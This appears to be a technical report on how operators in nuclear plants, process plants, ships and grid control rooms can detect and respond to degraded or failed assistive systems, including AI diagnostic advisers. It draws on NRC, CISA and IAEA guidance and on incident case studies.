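# What operators should do when an AI assistive system is degraded or has failed

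## Assistive systems, their failure and the operator's tasks

An assistive system is a computer system that informs, diagnoses or recommends while a person decides and acts. Control rooms in power stations and chemical plants use such systems to filter alarms and suggest what has gone wrong. Airliners carry one that displays a recommended climb or descent when another aircraft comes too close, and hospitals and grid control centres also use assistive systems. In this report, the operator is the person who runs the plant, aircraft, network or care process with this help, although in industry the word often means the company that owns the equipment. Assistive systems sometimes work badly or stop, and the operator remains responsible for the task when they do. Designers, trainers and procedure writers have to decide in advance what operators should do then, because there may be little time to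 work it out when it happens.

*Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (NUREG/CR-7264), published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in December 2025, reviews standards, experiments and plant events. The experiments used conventional displays, sensors and software. AI has a shorter operating record. *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (2025), from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), reports that researchers have worked on AI fault diagnosis for nuclear plants for several decades, but that the industry still has gaps to close before it can move such tools from research into operation. Most of what follows about losing an aid is therefore based on conventional automation, and applying it to AI is plausible but largely untested.

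### Systems that advise and automation that acts

Many of these systems are computerized operator support systems, also called operator advisory systems. *A Computerized Operator Support System Prototype* (Thomas, Boring and colleagues, 2013) describes this class. A typical system monitors a process for abnormal conditions, diagnoses faults, predicts the plant's future state, recommends countermeasures and helps the operator choose among them.

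The idea dates back to at least the mid-1980s, when a paper proposed a system for German nuclear plants that would diagnose disturbances automatically and present only the essential alarms. Thomas and colleagues had no information on how its tests went. The Halden Reactor Project, a research programme in Norway, has since developed several support systems, and a gasification power plant in Sicily installed one that covers start-up, shutdown and abnormal situations. Airlines adopted the idea on the largest scale, with the collision avoidance system already mentioned and one that warns pilots of terrain ahead.

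All of these systems assist a person, whereas a control system acts on the plant directly. The collision avoidance system, for example, recommends a rate of climb and the pilot decides whether to follow it, while a tank-level controller opens the valve itself. Thomas and colleagues infer from this that the operator must be able to follow an assistive system's reasoning, and that the system must run on a timescale that lets the operator interact with it. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, makes a similar distinction for AI in nuclear plants. One kind of AI advises operators by filtering alarms or helping with diagnosis, which adds to their own analysis. Another kind bypasses the control room and acts on the plant, and operators can at most interrupt it.

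When a controller fails, somebody has to take over the valve, often quickly. A failed adviser moves no valve, but it leaves operators with missing or wrong information, which can still affect the plant through their actions. The NRC analysed 22 ways in which part of a digital controller for feedwater, the water supplied to a steam generator, could degrade. In one of them, the failed signal feeds only a display, not the controller. The display would show a falsely low water level, and an operator who believed it might add water until a high level tripped the reactor. The NRC considers that trip unlikely because operators have other readings to compare.

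Some products both advise the operator and act on their own. An on-screen procedure, for example, may show the operator each step and, once authorised, carry out a series of steps by itself. When a system like that breaks down, the crew needs to know whether it has lost the advice, the automatic action or both.

### The diagnostic adviser

The running example is a fictional diagnostic adviser used by operators in the control room of a process plant. When a fault sets off a burst of alarms, the adviser ranks the likely causes and links to the matching procedure. For example, it might rank a leaking heat exchanger first, a stuck valve second and a faulty level sensor third, and link to the leak procedure. A machine-learning model produces the ranking from the same sensors that feed the control-room displays. The adviser does not operate any equipment. Without it, the operators have a backup,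 meaning another way to do the task, which consists of the raw alarm list, the trend displays and a binder of paper procedures.

The design resembles the prototype that Thomas and colleagues built on a full-scale control-room simulator. In one demonstration, the prototype identifies a coolant leak, suggests actions to contain it and links to the procedure. In another, a pump trips for a reason the prototype cannot identify, and it offers the operator a procedure without a diagnosis. The connection to the diagnosis software was simulated in that 2013 version, so the demonstrations illustrate the concept but provide little evidence of accuracy.

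### Degraded and failed

The NRC uses "degraded" for everything from a minor loss of function to complete failure. That suits a regulator who wants designers to consider the whole range, but operators need to distinguish degradation from failure. In this report, a degraded system still works but falls short of its intended function, while a failed system cannot perform its function. An NRC finding about "degraded conditions" may concern either.

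The NRC's guidance supports distinguishing degraded systems from failed ones. According to the guidance, crews easily recognise the complete failure of a computer-based procedure system, but subtler degradations may be hard to notice and still affect the information on the screens. The distinction also matters in practice because only a degraded system leaves operators a choice about whether to keep using it.

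Whether an assistive system is degraded or has failed depends on the task. If the diagnostic adviser slows down and takes four minutes to produce a ranking, it is degraded but still useful for a heat exchanger that fouls over several days. If the crew must stop a pressure rise within two minutes, the adviser has failed because its ranking arrives too late.

The intended function is harder to define for an AI system. Bye points out that engineers can, to a certain extent, validate machine-learning algorithms to give the same output for the same input, while large language models can hallucinate. He says AI engineers might offer a figure of 94 per cent correct, which is far below what nuclear process control requires. Suppose the adviser's designers had promised that figure. One wrong ranking would then be no evidence of degradation, because a healthy adviser gets about six in every hundred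 wrong. The crew also couldn't tell from that one case whether the adviser's accuracy had fallen to 80 per cent. Calling such a system "degraded" means little until someone specifies how accurate it should be.

### What operators do, and where the aid comes in

The NRC breaks the operator's work into four tasks, and a breakdown in any of them can lead to error.

Operators first monitor the plant and detect changes, using information from panels, screens and colleagues in the field. A large plant has too many parameters for anyone to follow, so an alarm system compares readings with set limits and alerts operators when a reading crosses one.

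Operators then have to assess the situation by working out whether conditions are acceptable and, if not, what is causing the problem. In this task, called situation assessment, they interpret current readings using a mental model, the understanding of the plant they have built up through education, training and experience. The result is a situation model, their picture of what is happening now. A disturbance analysis system supports this task, and so does the diagnostic adviser when it ranks causes.

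Situation assessment deserves particular attention. It accounted for 70 per cent of the crews' errors in simulator experiments published in 1991 and cited by the NRC. The figure is old and comes from nuclear crews without AI, but the reasoning behind the NRC's concern does not depend on it. Operators who misunderstand the situation may take one wrong action after another, each consistent with what they believe. If they understand the situation but press the wrong button, they have a good chance of noticing because the plant does not respond as they expect. A wrong ranking that the adviser displays with high confidence could cause a crew to misread the situation and make such a series of errors.

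Response planning means deciding what to do. Paper or on-screen procedures settle much of this in advance, and the adviser's link helps the crew find the right one faster. Even with good procedures, the crew still has to identify its goals, select the procedure, judge whether the prescribed steps will achieve those goals, and adapt the steps if they will not.

In the last task, response implementation, the operator carries out the actions and checks that the plant responds. An on-screen procedure can help by letting the operator move a valve from the procedure page and showing when the valve is moving, as the prototype of Thomas and colleagues does. A typical slip in this task is the mode error, in which an operator acts believing that a control is in one mode when it is in another.

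Using this list of tasks, plant staff can identify fairly precisely what they lose when a given system fails. If the diagnostic adviser stops, the alarms still sound and the valves still respond to commands, but the crew loses help with situation assessment and with choosing a procedure. The crew also takes on some work that the NRC classes as secondary, such as calling up extra displays to replace the missing information, which draws attention away from the plant.

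### The stages of an episode

A failure might begin when a level sensor in the process plant drifts and the adviser, which uses its signal, starts to rank the wrong causes highest. This onset may go unnoticed. Detection comes when an operator sees that the top-ranked cause does not fit the other readings. The operator then has to establish whether the fault is in the adviser or the plant, since either could produce the same odd reading. Next, the crew decides whether to rely on the adviser as before, keep using it with extra checks, or set it aside. If they set it aside, they work without it and diagnose from alarm lists and trends. During restoration, technicians repair the sensor and check the rankings, and someone with the authority to do so decides that operators may rely on the adviser again.

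The time between the onset of a failure and its detection varies. When a screen goes dark, the crew notices at once and has no decision to make about further use. When the loss is silent, meaning that the system gives no alert, detection may take weeks.

The NRC covers most of these stages, though under separate headings. It expects operators to detect degradation, distinguish it from process failures, and switch to backup systems when they lose a function they need. It recommends training on when to override a degraded system and how to return to it after repair. It is less definite about whether operators should keep using a degraded system. For example, it asks designers to consider whether operators who detect an instrument failure should stop using the graphic display that depends on it.

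### Calm operation and disturbance

If an adviser stops working on a quiet night shift, the crew does not need it at that moment because there are no alarms to rank. The crew can call maintenance and get out the paper procedures. The danger is that a fault could occur before the adviser is repaired.

Industry guidance published in 2004 by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), and summarised by the NRC, describes what a plant might do if it loses its normal control-room interfaces. It might shut down at once, hold its current state for a specified period, continue to change power, or handle upsets and emergencies using its backups. How capable the backups must be depends on which of these the plant intends to do. The holding option applies only if the reactor is at power and no secondary event has occurred.

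When an aid fails during a disturbance, the crew loses it at a time when they could use it, and they have to change how they work while plant conditions are changing. Three cases in the NRC's review are relevant to how well crews make that change.

The most encouraging evidence comes from crews training with computer-based emergency procedures on a full-scope simulator, who lost the procedure system during one of the simulated disturbances. They managed to switch to paper procedures and conventional displays. Work that had mainly occupied one or two people now took three. But the loss came early in the scenario, and the crews were fairly new to the computer system, so they were returning to something familiar. The NRC warns that the switch might be much harder for crews who normally work with the computer system.

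At Halden, two crews of reactor operators went through simulated accidents in which some indications were missing or wrong. The crews noticed the faulty indications in most scenarios, and missed them when they were focused on the details of a procedure or another part of the accident. Even when they noticed, they needed extra time to identify the problem, and the instrument failures also led crews to use incorrect procedures. With only two crews, the researchers could draw qualitative conclusions at best.

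The third case is real and happened at a chemical plant. A process upset overloaded the control computer until it stopped updating the operators' screens. The operators did not know the readings were out of date and moved valves fully open or fully closed while waiting for the display to respond. This worsened the upset and led to an emergency shutdown.

None of these cases compares the same loss in calm and disturbed conditions, so they do not show how large the difference is. In the chemical plant, the upset itself caused the loss, so a plant cannot assume that its aid and its process will fail independently. The diagnostic adviser's task is hardest during an alarm burst, when the most data arrives and the process is in a state that its training examples may not cover. Writers of procedures should probably plan separately for losses during a disturbance, even if losses in calm conditions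 turn out to be more common.

### Where the question came from

In 2008 the NRC identified 64 human-performance questions that new technology would raise in nuclear plants. Fourteen experts from vendors, utilities, research organisations and regulators helped to sort them into four priority classes. Operation with degraded instrumentation and controls was among the 20 in the top class. The industry had independently raised the same concern in a 2006 report, in which EPRI and the Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association, asked for practical criteria for handling failed control-room interfaces, including when operators should switch to backups.

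Brookhaven National Laboratory drafted guidance for the NRC in 2010. After revision and peer review, the guidance became part of the third revision of NUREG-0700, the NRC's guidelines for reviewing control-room interfaces, in July 2020. The full technical basis came out only in December 2025, as NUREG/CR-7264.

The guidance is for NRC staff who review plant designs, and its criteria are not binding. The criteria include alarms when instrumentation fails, displays that mark invalid data, and backup systems. The guidance gives less detail on the industry's question about when to switch. The NRC expects each applicant to work out the backups and compensatory actions for its own plant, and in its list of topics for future research it calls the current treatment of backup systems piecemeal.

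## How assistive systems degrade and how operators find out

Before a crew can switch to a backup, someone has to notice that the aid is malfunctioning. How hard that is depends mostly on the type of malfunction.

### What the operator sees

A complete outage usually leaves a blank window or an error message. But some aids show nothing when the plant is running normally, so a failed one looks the same as a working one with nothing to report. The NRC describes a control room whose overhead alarm panel locked up, leaving the crew without alarms for over an hour. An operator discovered the failure when an auxiliary printer recorded an alarm but the matching window on the panel stayed dark. The diagnostic adviser has the same weakness, since it has nothing to rank when the plant is running normally.

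Stale data are harder to spot because the values on the screen were correct a while ago. When a processor locks up, the display may freeze on a value well inside the normal range. Shorter delays can make operators overcorrect. An operator who raises a pump's speed and sees no change may raise it again, and the pump then speeds up far more than he intended. An adviser that receives late data ranks possible causes based on the plant's state some minutes earlier, and the operator can't tell this from the ranking.

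When a gauge loses its sensor, it can go blank or drop off the scale. A machine-learning model usually needs a value for every input, so its designers may program the software to replace a missing value with the last reading or an average. Unless the software also flags the missing value, the operator sees a ranking that looks normal but rests on less evidence than usual.

An assistive system that is working correctly can still give operators wrong information if a sensor feeds it a false reading. At the Dresden nuclear plant in Illinois, a position sensor showed a relief valve as closed when it had failed open. The operators misunderstood the plant's condition and were surprised when the temperature rose in the pool that receives the valve's steam. Software that processes readings can introduce a similar error. In June 2006, a program at the St. Lucie plant in Florida calculated a feedwater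 flow slightly below the actual flow, and the plant used that figure to calculate reactor power. The control room therefore displayed a power level below the actual one, and an operator raised reactor power above the licensed limit.

Trained models can also degrade while every sensor is working. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, describes model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate over time as it receives data that its training data did not represent. This can happen after a change in the production process. If the process plant switches to a raw material that fouls its heat exchangers faster, the adviser may keep ranking a leak first because such temperatures used to indicate one.

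Using a system outside the range of its training data can do the same damage in a single event. Each reading may be within that range even though the combination never appeared in the data. In either case, the operator sees the usual layout and quite possibly the usual confidence level.

A language-model assistant can also fabricate an answer, for instance by citing a procedure step that does not exist. The reply is fluent and looks correct to the operator until somebody looks up the step. According to CISA, language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in industrial plants.

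If the model runs on a provider's computers, operators can at least see an outage there, because they get an error message or no reply. CISA advises plant owners to ask whether a product can run on site or without continuous access to the vendor's cloud. This matters most where an event that disturbs the plant could also cut its internet connection.

A provider may also replace the model without notice. The screen stays the same, but the assistant may respond differently to the same alarms. One odd answer is weak evidence of a change, because developers usually build in some randomness, so even an unchanged model may answer the same question in two ways. CISA wants vendors to disclose any indication that their AI can give improper advice, but that would not cover a new version's undiscovered flaws, which can take a while to emerge. The NRC reviews a 2008 analysis by Geddes and colleagues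 of 322 events with conventional digital systems, which found that most reported defects came to light within one or two fuel cycles of the system entering service. A fuel cycle typically lasts a year and a half to two years.

### Checks on the system and its data

Operators first need to establish whether the system is running at all. A clock on the display shows whether the screen is still refreshing, but not whether the model behind it is still receiving data. Status indicators can also mislead. At the Perry plant in Ohio in 2007, a status light showed a power supply as normal when it could no longer carry its full load. When a second supply failed, both turbine-driven feedwater pumps tripped. A better test of the adviser would be to feed a recorded alarm burst with a known cause through the model at the start of each shift and compare the ranking with the expected one.

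Software range checks reject a reading that the instrument or the plant could not produce, such as a tank level of minus 5 per cent. A rate-of-change check catches a level that falls from 60 per cent to zero in one second. Neither check catches a sensor that sticks at 60 per cent or drifts upward by one percentage point a day.

To catch these faults, engineers install several sensors and compare their readings. If two level sensors show 60 and 45 per cent, something is wrong, but the readings don't show which sensor is faulty. A third sensor that shows 61 usually identifies the faulty one, unless two of the sensors share a fault, such as the same calibration mistake. The NRC says software should exclude failed instruments before averaging the rest, because averaging can mask a failure. For example, readings of 60, 61 and 0 per cent average about 40 per cent.

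Where there is no second sensor, engineers can use analytical redundancy, which means calculating what a reading should be from other readings and a physical law. The NRC's example is a reactor's coolant. In steady operation, the heat that the coolant carries away equals its flow multiplied by its specific heat and its rise in temperature. Suppose the reactor produces 3,000 MW of heat, the specific heat is 5.5 kJ/kg K and the coolant warms by 33 K on its way through the core. Then:

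flow = 3,000,000 kW ÷ (5.5 kJ/kg K × 33 K) ≈ 16,500 kg/s

A display that shows 14,000 kg/s is about 2,500 kg/s, or 15 per cent, below the calculated flow. Ordinary measurement error would not explain the gap. If the heat figure were uncertain by 2 per cent and the temperature rise by 1 K, the calculated flow would be uncertain by only about 600 kg/s.

The equation shows that the readings cannot all be right, but any one of them could be the culprit:

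| If the only wrong reading is | it shows | and the true value is about |
|---|---|---|
| Coolant flow | 14,000 kg/s | 16,500 kg/s |
| Heat output | 3,000 MW | 2,540 MW |
| Temperature rise | 33 K | 39 K |

To tell which of these is at fault, the operator needs another reading that depends on only some of them. A second flow meter that shows 16,400 kg/s would suggest that the first meter is faulty. The readings must also be independent of one another. If the plant calculates its heat output from the same flow meter, a low flow reading produces a low heat figure, so the equation still balances and the fault goes undetected. The steady-state equation is also least dependable during a fast disturbance, which may be when the crew has the greatest need for it.

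The operator then has to see the result. Under the NRC's NUREG-0700 guidelines, displayed data should be labeled valid if they passed their checks, invalid if they failed, and unvalidated if the software could not check them, perhaps because a redundant sensor was out of service. An unvalidated reading may be accurate, and trained operators may still find it useful. The NRC applies "invalid" even to data that are only suspected of poor quality, so in the coolant example all three readings would be labeled invalid until further evidence cleared two of them.

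### What NUREG-0700 expects of the displays

The quality labels are in Section 14.3 of NUREG-0700, which covers the source and validity of information. Designers should validate data in real time where possible and let operators call up the individual sensor readings when validation fails. Operators should also be able to tell whether a value was entered by hand, measured directly by a sensor, derived, or synthetic. A derived value stands in for a measurement that a sensor could have made, as when software infers the flow into a tank from the change in level. A synthetic value, such as the overall status of a safety function, is something that no sensor could measure. The adviser's ranking is closest to a synthetic value, and a bad sensor can distort it in the same way.

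Section 14.1 covers displays of the system's own condition. Operators should have a graphical overview of the instrumentation and control system to check its state at a glance, with more detailed pages beneath it to look for the cause of a problem. The displays should show how well each subsystem is performing, so that operators can detect degradation by comparing current performance with what they expect. They should also show when the system is working properly. An operator who has doubts should be able to request a check without disturbing the plant.

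Under Section 14.2, which covers changes in that condition, designers should grade alerts by how urgently the operator must act and keep alarms for cases that need immediate action. Lower grades cover conditions such as a lost backup channel, an overloaded component or a delay in updating the screens. Some of these alerts should go to maintenance staff instead of the control room. Operators should get an alarm when a system can no longer perform its function and the loss affects important operator actions. A failed instrument should change the display obviously, for example by sending a needle off the scale. The displays should also help operators find the cause. The NRC warns that automation can hide a fault elsewhere in the plant by compensating for it until it no longer can.

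Most of the NRC's examples in these guidelines are conventional, such as power, ranges, delays and redundancy. The guideline on performance could also cover an adviser's accuracy, but accuracy is much harder to measure than a network delay.

### Telling a system fault from a plant fault

A crew that notices an odd reading may still misinterpret it, because a fault in the system can look like a fault in the plant. For example, the water level in a pressuriser, the tank that regulates a reactor's coolant pressure, may appear to drop when only the sensor has failed. An operator may open a valve to raise the level, see no change and conclude that the valve is stuck. Responding to a fault that does not exist may do harm. Crews can also make the opposite mistake of dismissing a real plant fault as a bad instrument, which leaves the fault untreated. The NRC suggests that this mistake may be the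 more important one. An adviser makes it easier to make, because operators can readily blame the software for a ranking that is correct but surprising.

In the NRC's analysis of the pressuriser, the actual level is either low or not, and the sensor is accurate, stuck at a normal value, failed low or failed high. The operator reaches the wrong assessment in four of the eight combinations. Designers can look for misleading readings in advance with a method that Kim and Seong proposed in 2008. Analysts use a plant simulator to record the pattern of readings for each serious accident and each sensor failure, then look for pairs of similar patterns.

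Several experiments have examined how sensor faults affect displays and their users. In 1993 Moray and colleagues tested a graphic display for the NRC that combined 35 sensor readings into one curve. Undergraduates, graduate students and professional nuclear operators watched nine scenarios on this display or on conventional gauges. In one scenario a fault made a pressure reading go to zero, and in another a level reading drifted down to zero.

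The graphic display seemed to improve detection and diagnosis in all three groups. The researchers did not analyse the two sensor faults separately, but they noticed that one failed sensor distorted the whole curve so much that it was extremely hard to interpret, even though the plant was normal. On the conventional gauges, the other 34 readings remained usable. The adviser's ranking also condenses many readings into one result, so it may be just as vulnerable to a single failed sensor, though this experiment cannot show that.

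Reising and Sanderson measured how well people tell process faults from sensor faults. Four groups of 11 college students ran a simulated pasteuriser and had to diagnose faults of both kinds. Two groups had a graphic display that made the relations between readings visible, and two had an ordinary diagram of pipes and instruments. Within each pair, one group had a full set of sensors and the other had a minimal set, with software calculating the missing values. The group with the graphic display and all the sensors did best and was the only one to get more than half the diagnoses right. The group with the same display and few sensors did worst.

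A tank with one pipe in and one pipe out shows why. Suppose the level sensor's reading drifts upward. If the inlet has no sensor, the software calculates the inflow from the rising level, and the display shows more liquid entering than leaving, which is consistent with the rising level but false. If both pipes have sensors, the display shows equal flows and a rising level, which cannot both be true, so the operator has a reason to suspect the level sensor.

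St-Cyr and Vicente studied noise, the random error in a reading. In three experiments, each with 20 students, participants controlled a simulated system of two heated water tanks. Half of the displays were plain diagrams, and the other half added graphics showing how the system was functioning. In the first experiment, students controlled the system more slowly and less stably as noise increased, whichever display they used. In the second, they completed 60 trials at a typical industrial noise level, then 50 in which the noise rose in steps to ten times that level. Completion times increased, and the increase was larger with the added graphics. In the third, St-Cyr raised the noise on selected sensors only, which is closer to what happens in a plant. Students with the plain diagram did no worse, but those with the added graphics performed worse and changed their strategy.

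Most of these participants were students with little training, and the simulated systems had few sensors. The NRC cautions that professionals in a full control room may behave quite differently. It also does not recommend abandoning graphic displays, since other research shows that they help operators, particularly in unexpected events. The point about the tank carries over most safely, because a value calculated from a faulty sensor cannot reveal the fault, no matter who is watching.

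The Halden study of two professional crews gives some idea of how experienced operators discover that a system is degraded. Typically, someone pointed out a suspect reading to the whole crew, and they checked it against other indicators. Sometimes they did something with a known effect, such as opening a valve, and noticed that the reading did not change. Operators also said they trusted the displays less after incorrect readings than after missing ones.

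### Two silent failures

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston around noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. It ran aground near Nantucket at about 22:25 the next evening, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the voyage largely from the officers' testimony.

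According to an NTSB letter about the accident (1997), the antenna cable of the ship's GPS receiver came loose about 52 minutes out of port. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from course and speed alone. It also marked its data as invalid, but the designers of the autopilot had not programmed it to detect the marks. The autopilot therefore stopped correcting for wind and current, and an east-north-easterly wind pushed the ship steadily off its track for about 33 hours.

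The crew had little to notice on the receiver. An account in the Revista Marítima Brasileira (2001), translated from a navigation retailer's catalogue, describes a one- or two-second alarm, as quiet as a wristwatch's, and a small "DR" on the screen. The latitude and longitude were still displayed in larger characters.

The ship also carried a Loran-C receiver, which used radio stations on land to find the ship's position and so did not depend on the GPS antenna. The officers plotted their hourly positions from GPS and treated Loran-C as a backup. The chief officer testified that he compared the two at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. That is hard to reconcile with the grounding four and a half hours later, when the ship was 17 miles from its supposed position. Even a one-mile difference was over three times the roughly 500 metres that the navigator expected near the United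 States.

Other signs followed. At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar target roughly where he expected a buoy marking the traffic lanes to be. Glare on the water kept him from confirming it by eye, but he told the master the ship had passed the buoy. Later the lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing further. When the master came to the bridge, the plotted positions and the radar map showed the ship within 200 metres of its track. Both relied on the GPS position, so their agreement did not confirm that it was correct.

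The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, their training, the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the signs. In another letter, the NTSB (1997) cited the poor layout of displays on the bridge. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* objects that the investigators concentrated on automation at the expense of basic seamanship. The crew had left the depth alarm set to zero; otherwise, according to the magazine, it would have sounded as the ship crossed earlier shoals. The two explanations are compatible, since basic seamanship includes checking a position against a source independent of the receiver that gave it.

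The second case is the failure of alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio electric utility, on the afternoon of 14 August 2003. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*, operators did not know that three high-voltage lines had gone out of service after touching trees, so they took no action that might have contained the outage. The blackout left 50 million people without power.

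The alarms had stopped at 14:14, about fifty minutes before the first of those lines tripped. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* shows that voltages in the area were falling by then. At one substation, the voltage was just below 96 per cent of nominal before the line tripped at 15:05 and around 93 per cent by 16:00. FirstEnergy's lower limit was 90 per cent, while neighbouring systems used 95 or more, so a range check with FirstEnergy's settings would have passed those readings.

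The regional grid coordinator, the Midwest ISO, was without a different aid that afternoon, its state estimator. The estimator combines thousands of measurements into one consistent picture of the grid, which other software uses to test what would happen if another line failed. Because the estimator lacked the correct status of a line that had tripped, it could not produce a usable solution. An analyst corrected the input but forgot to switch the automatic runs back on, so the coordinator worked without an effective estimator for much of the afternoon.

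The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout* lists among the causes FirstEnergy's lack of procedures to keep operators continually aware of the state of their critical monitoring tools. Later grid rules addressed this gap. The North American Electric Reliability Council's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation and traces the causes to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations. That seems right as far as prevention goes, because software will sometimes stop and the operators had no routine for finding out when it had.

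### Detecting drift in a deployed model

On the ship, an independent reading could have exposed the failure. Model drift is harder to catch this way because all the adviser's inputs may be valid, and the crew learns whether the ranking was right only after technicians find the real cause.

CISA recommends logging a model's inputs and outputs, setting safe operating bounds, and looking for anomalies. In its example, a model predicts when equipment will need maintenance, a statistical check flags predictions far from the usual values, and operators see the results on their normal screens. CISA also suggests training staff to check a model's output against other evidence, such as vibration readings or their own senses. It gives no figures for how often these measures catch drift, and it calls it an open question whether tools that explain a model's reasoning are adequate for industrial plants.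 A check for unusual outputs can also miss drift, because a drifting model may name a cause that is common but wrong.

Counting confirmed errors is more direct, but it takes time. Suppose the adviser that should be right in 94 per cent of cases has slipped to 80 per cent. The plant reviews the adviser's rankings in batches of 50 and investigates if seven or more are wrong. An adviser still working at 94 per cent would reach that limit in about 3 per cent of batches, and the degraded one would reach it in about 90 per cent. But at one alarm burst a week, 50 cases take nearly a year to collect. With batches of 20 and a limit of four errors, the false alarm rate stays at about 3 per cent, but the check misses the degraded adviser in about 40 per cent of batches.

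Replaying recorded cases with known causes is much faster, and it works well for detecting unannounced version changes. Because the inputs are fixed, a clear shift in the answers points to a change in the model, although a language model needs several runs per case to allow for its randomness. The same test can miss drift altogether, because if the plant has changed and the model hasn't, the model will still answer the old cases correctly. To catch drift, staff need cases from the plant as it runs now, with causes that technicians have confirmed.

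## The role operators are given when an assistive system fails

When a crew discovers that its assistive system is faulty, the process keeps running and someone still has to interpret the alarms. Plant management can decide beforehand what operators will do then. Every option depends on things a crew can't improvise, such as a working set of gauges, a spare colleague or permission to cut production.

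### Four possible roles

Operators can do the task by hand, using the backup. They need accurate readings that don't pass through the failed system. If a drifting level sensor caused the adviser's bad rankings, the crew's trend display will be wrong too. The operators need no new authority, since diagnosing faults is already their job, but the work takes more people and more time. The simulator crews who lost their computer-based procedures needed three people instead of one or two.

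If the system is only degraded, operators can keep using it and check each output before they act. Someone must then compare each ranking with evidence that comes from neither the adviser nor the suspect sensor. The radar map on the *Royal Majesty* did not provide such evidence. Each check takes time, even when the ranking turns out to be right. Operators in this role also need the authority to reject a recommendation that looks doubtful, without first proving it wrong.

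Operators can also put the process in a safer state and wait, for example by halving the feed or shutting down. They don't have to know what caused the alarms, only that the new state is safe whatever the cause, which engineers have to establish in advance. One or two people can often make the change quickly. But lost production costs money, so operators may not have the authority to act alone. If the shift supervisor has to phone a manager before cutting the feed, the crew has less time to prevent harm. Some processes, such as flying an airliner or treating a patient, also have no safe state in which operators can wait for the system to be restored.

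Finally, the crew can pass the task to another team, such as a neighbouring control room or a remote support centre. The receiving team needs to know the state of the plant, what the crew has already done and which readings the crew distrusts. It also needs enough staff and the authority to act. *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* (Morrow and Hughes Green, 2026) warns that unclear responsibilities can lead to hesitation or conflicting actions at critical moments. Morrow and Hughes Green, human factors specialists at the NRC, were writing about reactors that distributed teams may one day run remotely. A handover also fails if the other team has lost its own tools, as FirstEnergy's regional coordinator had on the afternoon of the 2003 blackout.

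A plan can combine these roles. For example, a crew might cut the feed first, then use the extra time to diagnose the fault by hand.

### Running the process and repairing the system

The person running the plant should normally not be the one who repairs the assistive system, because an operator who is restarting software during an alarm burst is not watching the pressure. The NRC notes that many low-level faults in digital systems never affect operations and that maintenance staff routinely resolve them. Operators need to be told about the faults that change what they can see or do.

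Separating the two jobs creates a risk that the two groups don't talk. According to the final report of the U.S.-Canada task force, FirstEnergy's computer staff knew that afternoon that servers had failed, and restarted them. They did not check with the control room whether the alarms were working again, and the operators did not know the alarms had failed. So the technician has to tell the crew what has stopped working and for roughly how long, and ask before restarting anything the crew may be using. The crew has to tell the technician what it saw, because an odd ranking at 02:10 may be the technician's best clue.

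An AI system's failure can also involve the vendor's model developers, who may be the only people able to explain a run of bad rankings and may be unreachable at night. CISA advises companies to define the roles of data owners, model developers and end users, partly to avoid confusion over who is responsible after an incident. On a small night shift, one person may have to act as both operator and technician. It then makes sense to run the plant first, with the adviser off, and leave the repair until help arrives.

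### The time budget

The time available largely determines which of these roles is realistic. Safety analysts account for this with credited operator actions, which are human actions they rely on to succeed within a stated time. For example, they might assume that operators at the process plant will stop a pressure rise within 30 minutes. If the operators can't, the analysis no longer shows that the plant is safe.

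The NRC (2016) explains how its staff judge such claims in Attachment A to chapter 18 of its Standard Review Plan. The attachment replaced an earlier Appendix 18-A, which covered manual actions that back up digital protection systems, and it applies to any manual action that supports a function important to safety. Applicants should show that the action is feasible and reliable, and that operators will stay able to perform it for as long as the analysis depends on it. The basic condition is:

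time required (detect + diagnose + decide + act) < time available

Engineers calculate the time available from how the plant behaves after the event. The time required comes from an analysis of what the operators have to do. The difference between the two is the margin.

Suppose the pressure in the process plant will reach its limit 30 minutes after a fault begins. With invented but plausible figures, in minutes, the budget looks like this:

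| Situation | Detect | Diagnose | Decide | Act | Time required | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The adviser ranks the right cause first | 4 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 17 | 13 |
| The adviser is off | 4 | 12 | 3 | 6 | 25 | 5 |
| The adviser ranks a wrong cause first | 4 | 6 + 12 | 3 | 6 | 31 | −1 |

In the last row, the crew spends four minutes getting the ranking and two more discovering that it doesn't fit the other readings. The crew then starts again by hand and misses the limit by a minute. With the adviser switched off, the same crew would have finished with five minutes to spare. The calculation assumes that the crew catches the mistake before acting on it. If the crew closed the wrong valve first, it might lose more time and bring the limit closer.

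On the same figures, a two-minute check of each output brings the total to 19 minutes when the ranking is right and 31 when it is wrong. If the degraded adviser is right 80 per cent of the time, the average is 0.8 × 19 + 0.2 × 31 = 21.4 minutes, which is faster than working by hand. But the average is the wrong thing to compare when the time limit is fixed, because the crew would miss the limit in one case out of five, whereas working by hand always takes 25 minutes in this example.

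More staff would help, because one operator could check the ranking while another diagnosed by hand from the start. A wrong ranking would then cause little delay, provided it didn't distract the second operator. Putting the process in a safer state would also help. If cutting the feed takes five minutes and moves the limit from 30 minutes to 60, even the worst case in the table needs only 36 of those 60 minutes.

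### How much margin is enough

The NRC prescribes no single figure for the margin. One method it accepts is to set the margin at the longest time operators would need to recover from any single credible error. In the example, believing a wrong ranking is surely a credible error, because even a working adviser is sometimes wrong. Recovery takes 31 − 17 = 14 minutes, since the crew loses six minutes on the wrong ranking and the eight that a correct one would have saved. The margin with the adviser is 13 minutes, one minute less than this method requires, although a crew with a correct ranking finishes comfortably.

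NRC staff look more closely at complex situations and at actions with little time margin, such as less than 30 minutes. In those cases, they expect at least two methods of validating the time estimate. Every row of the table is well under 30 minutes.

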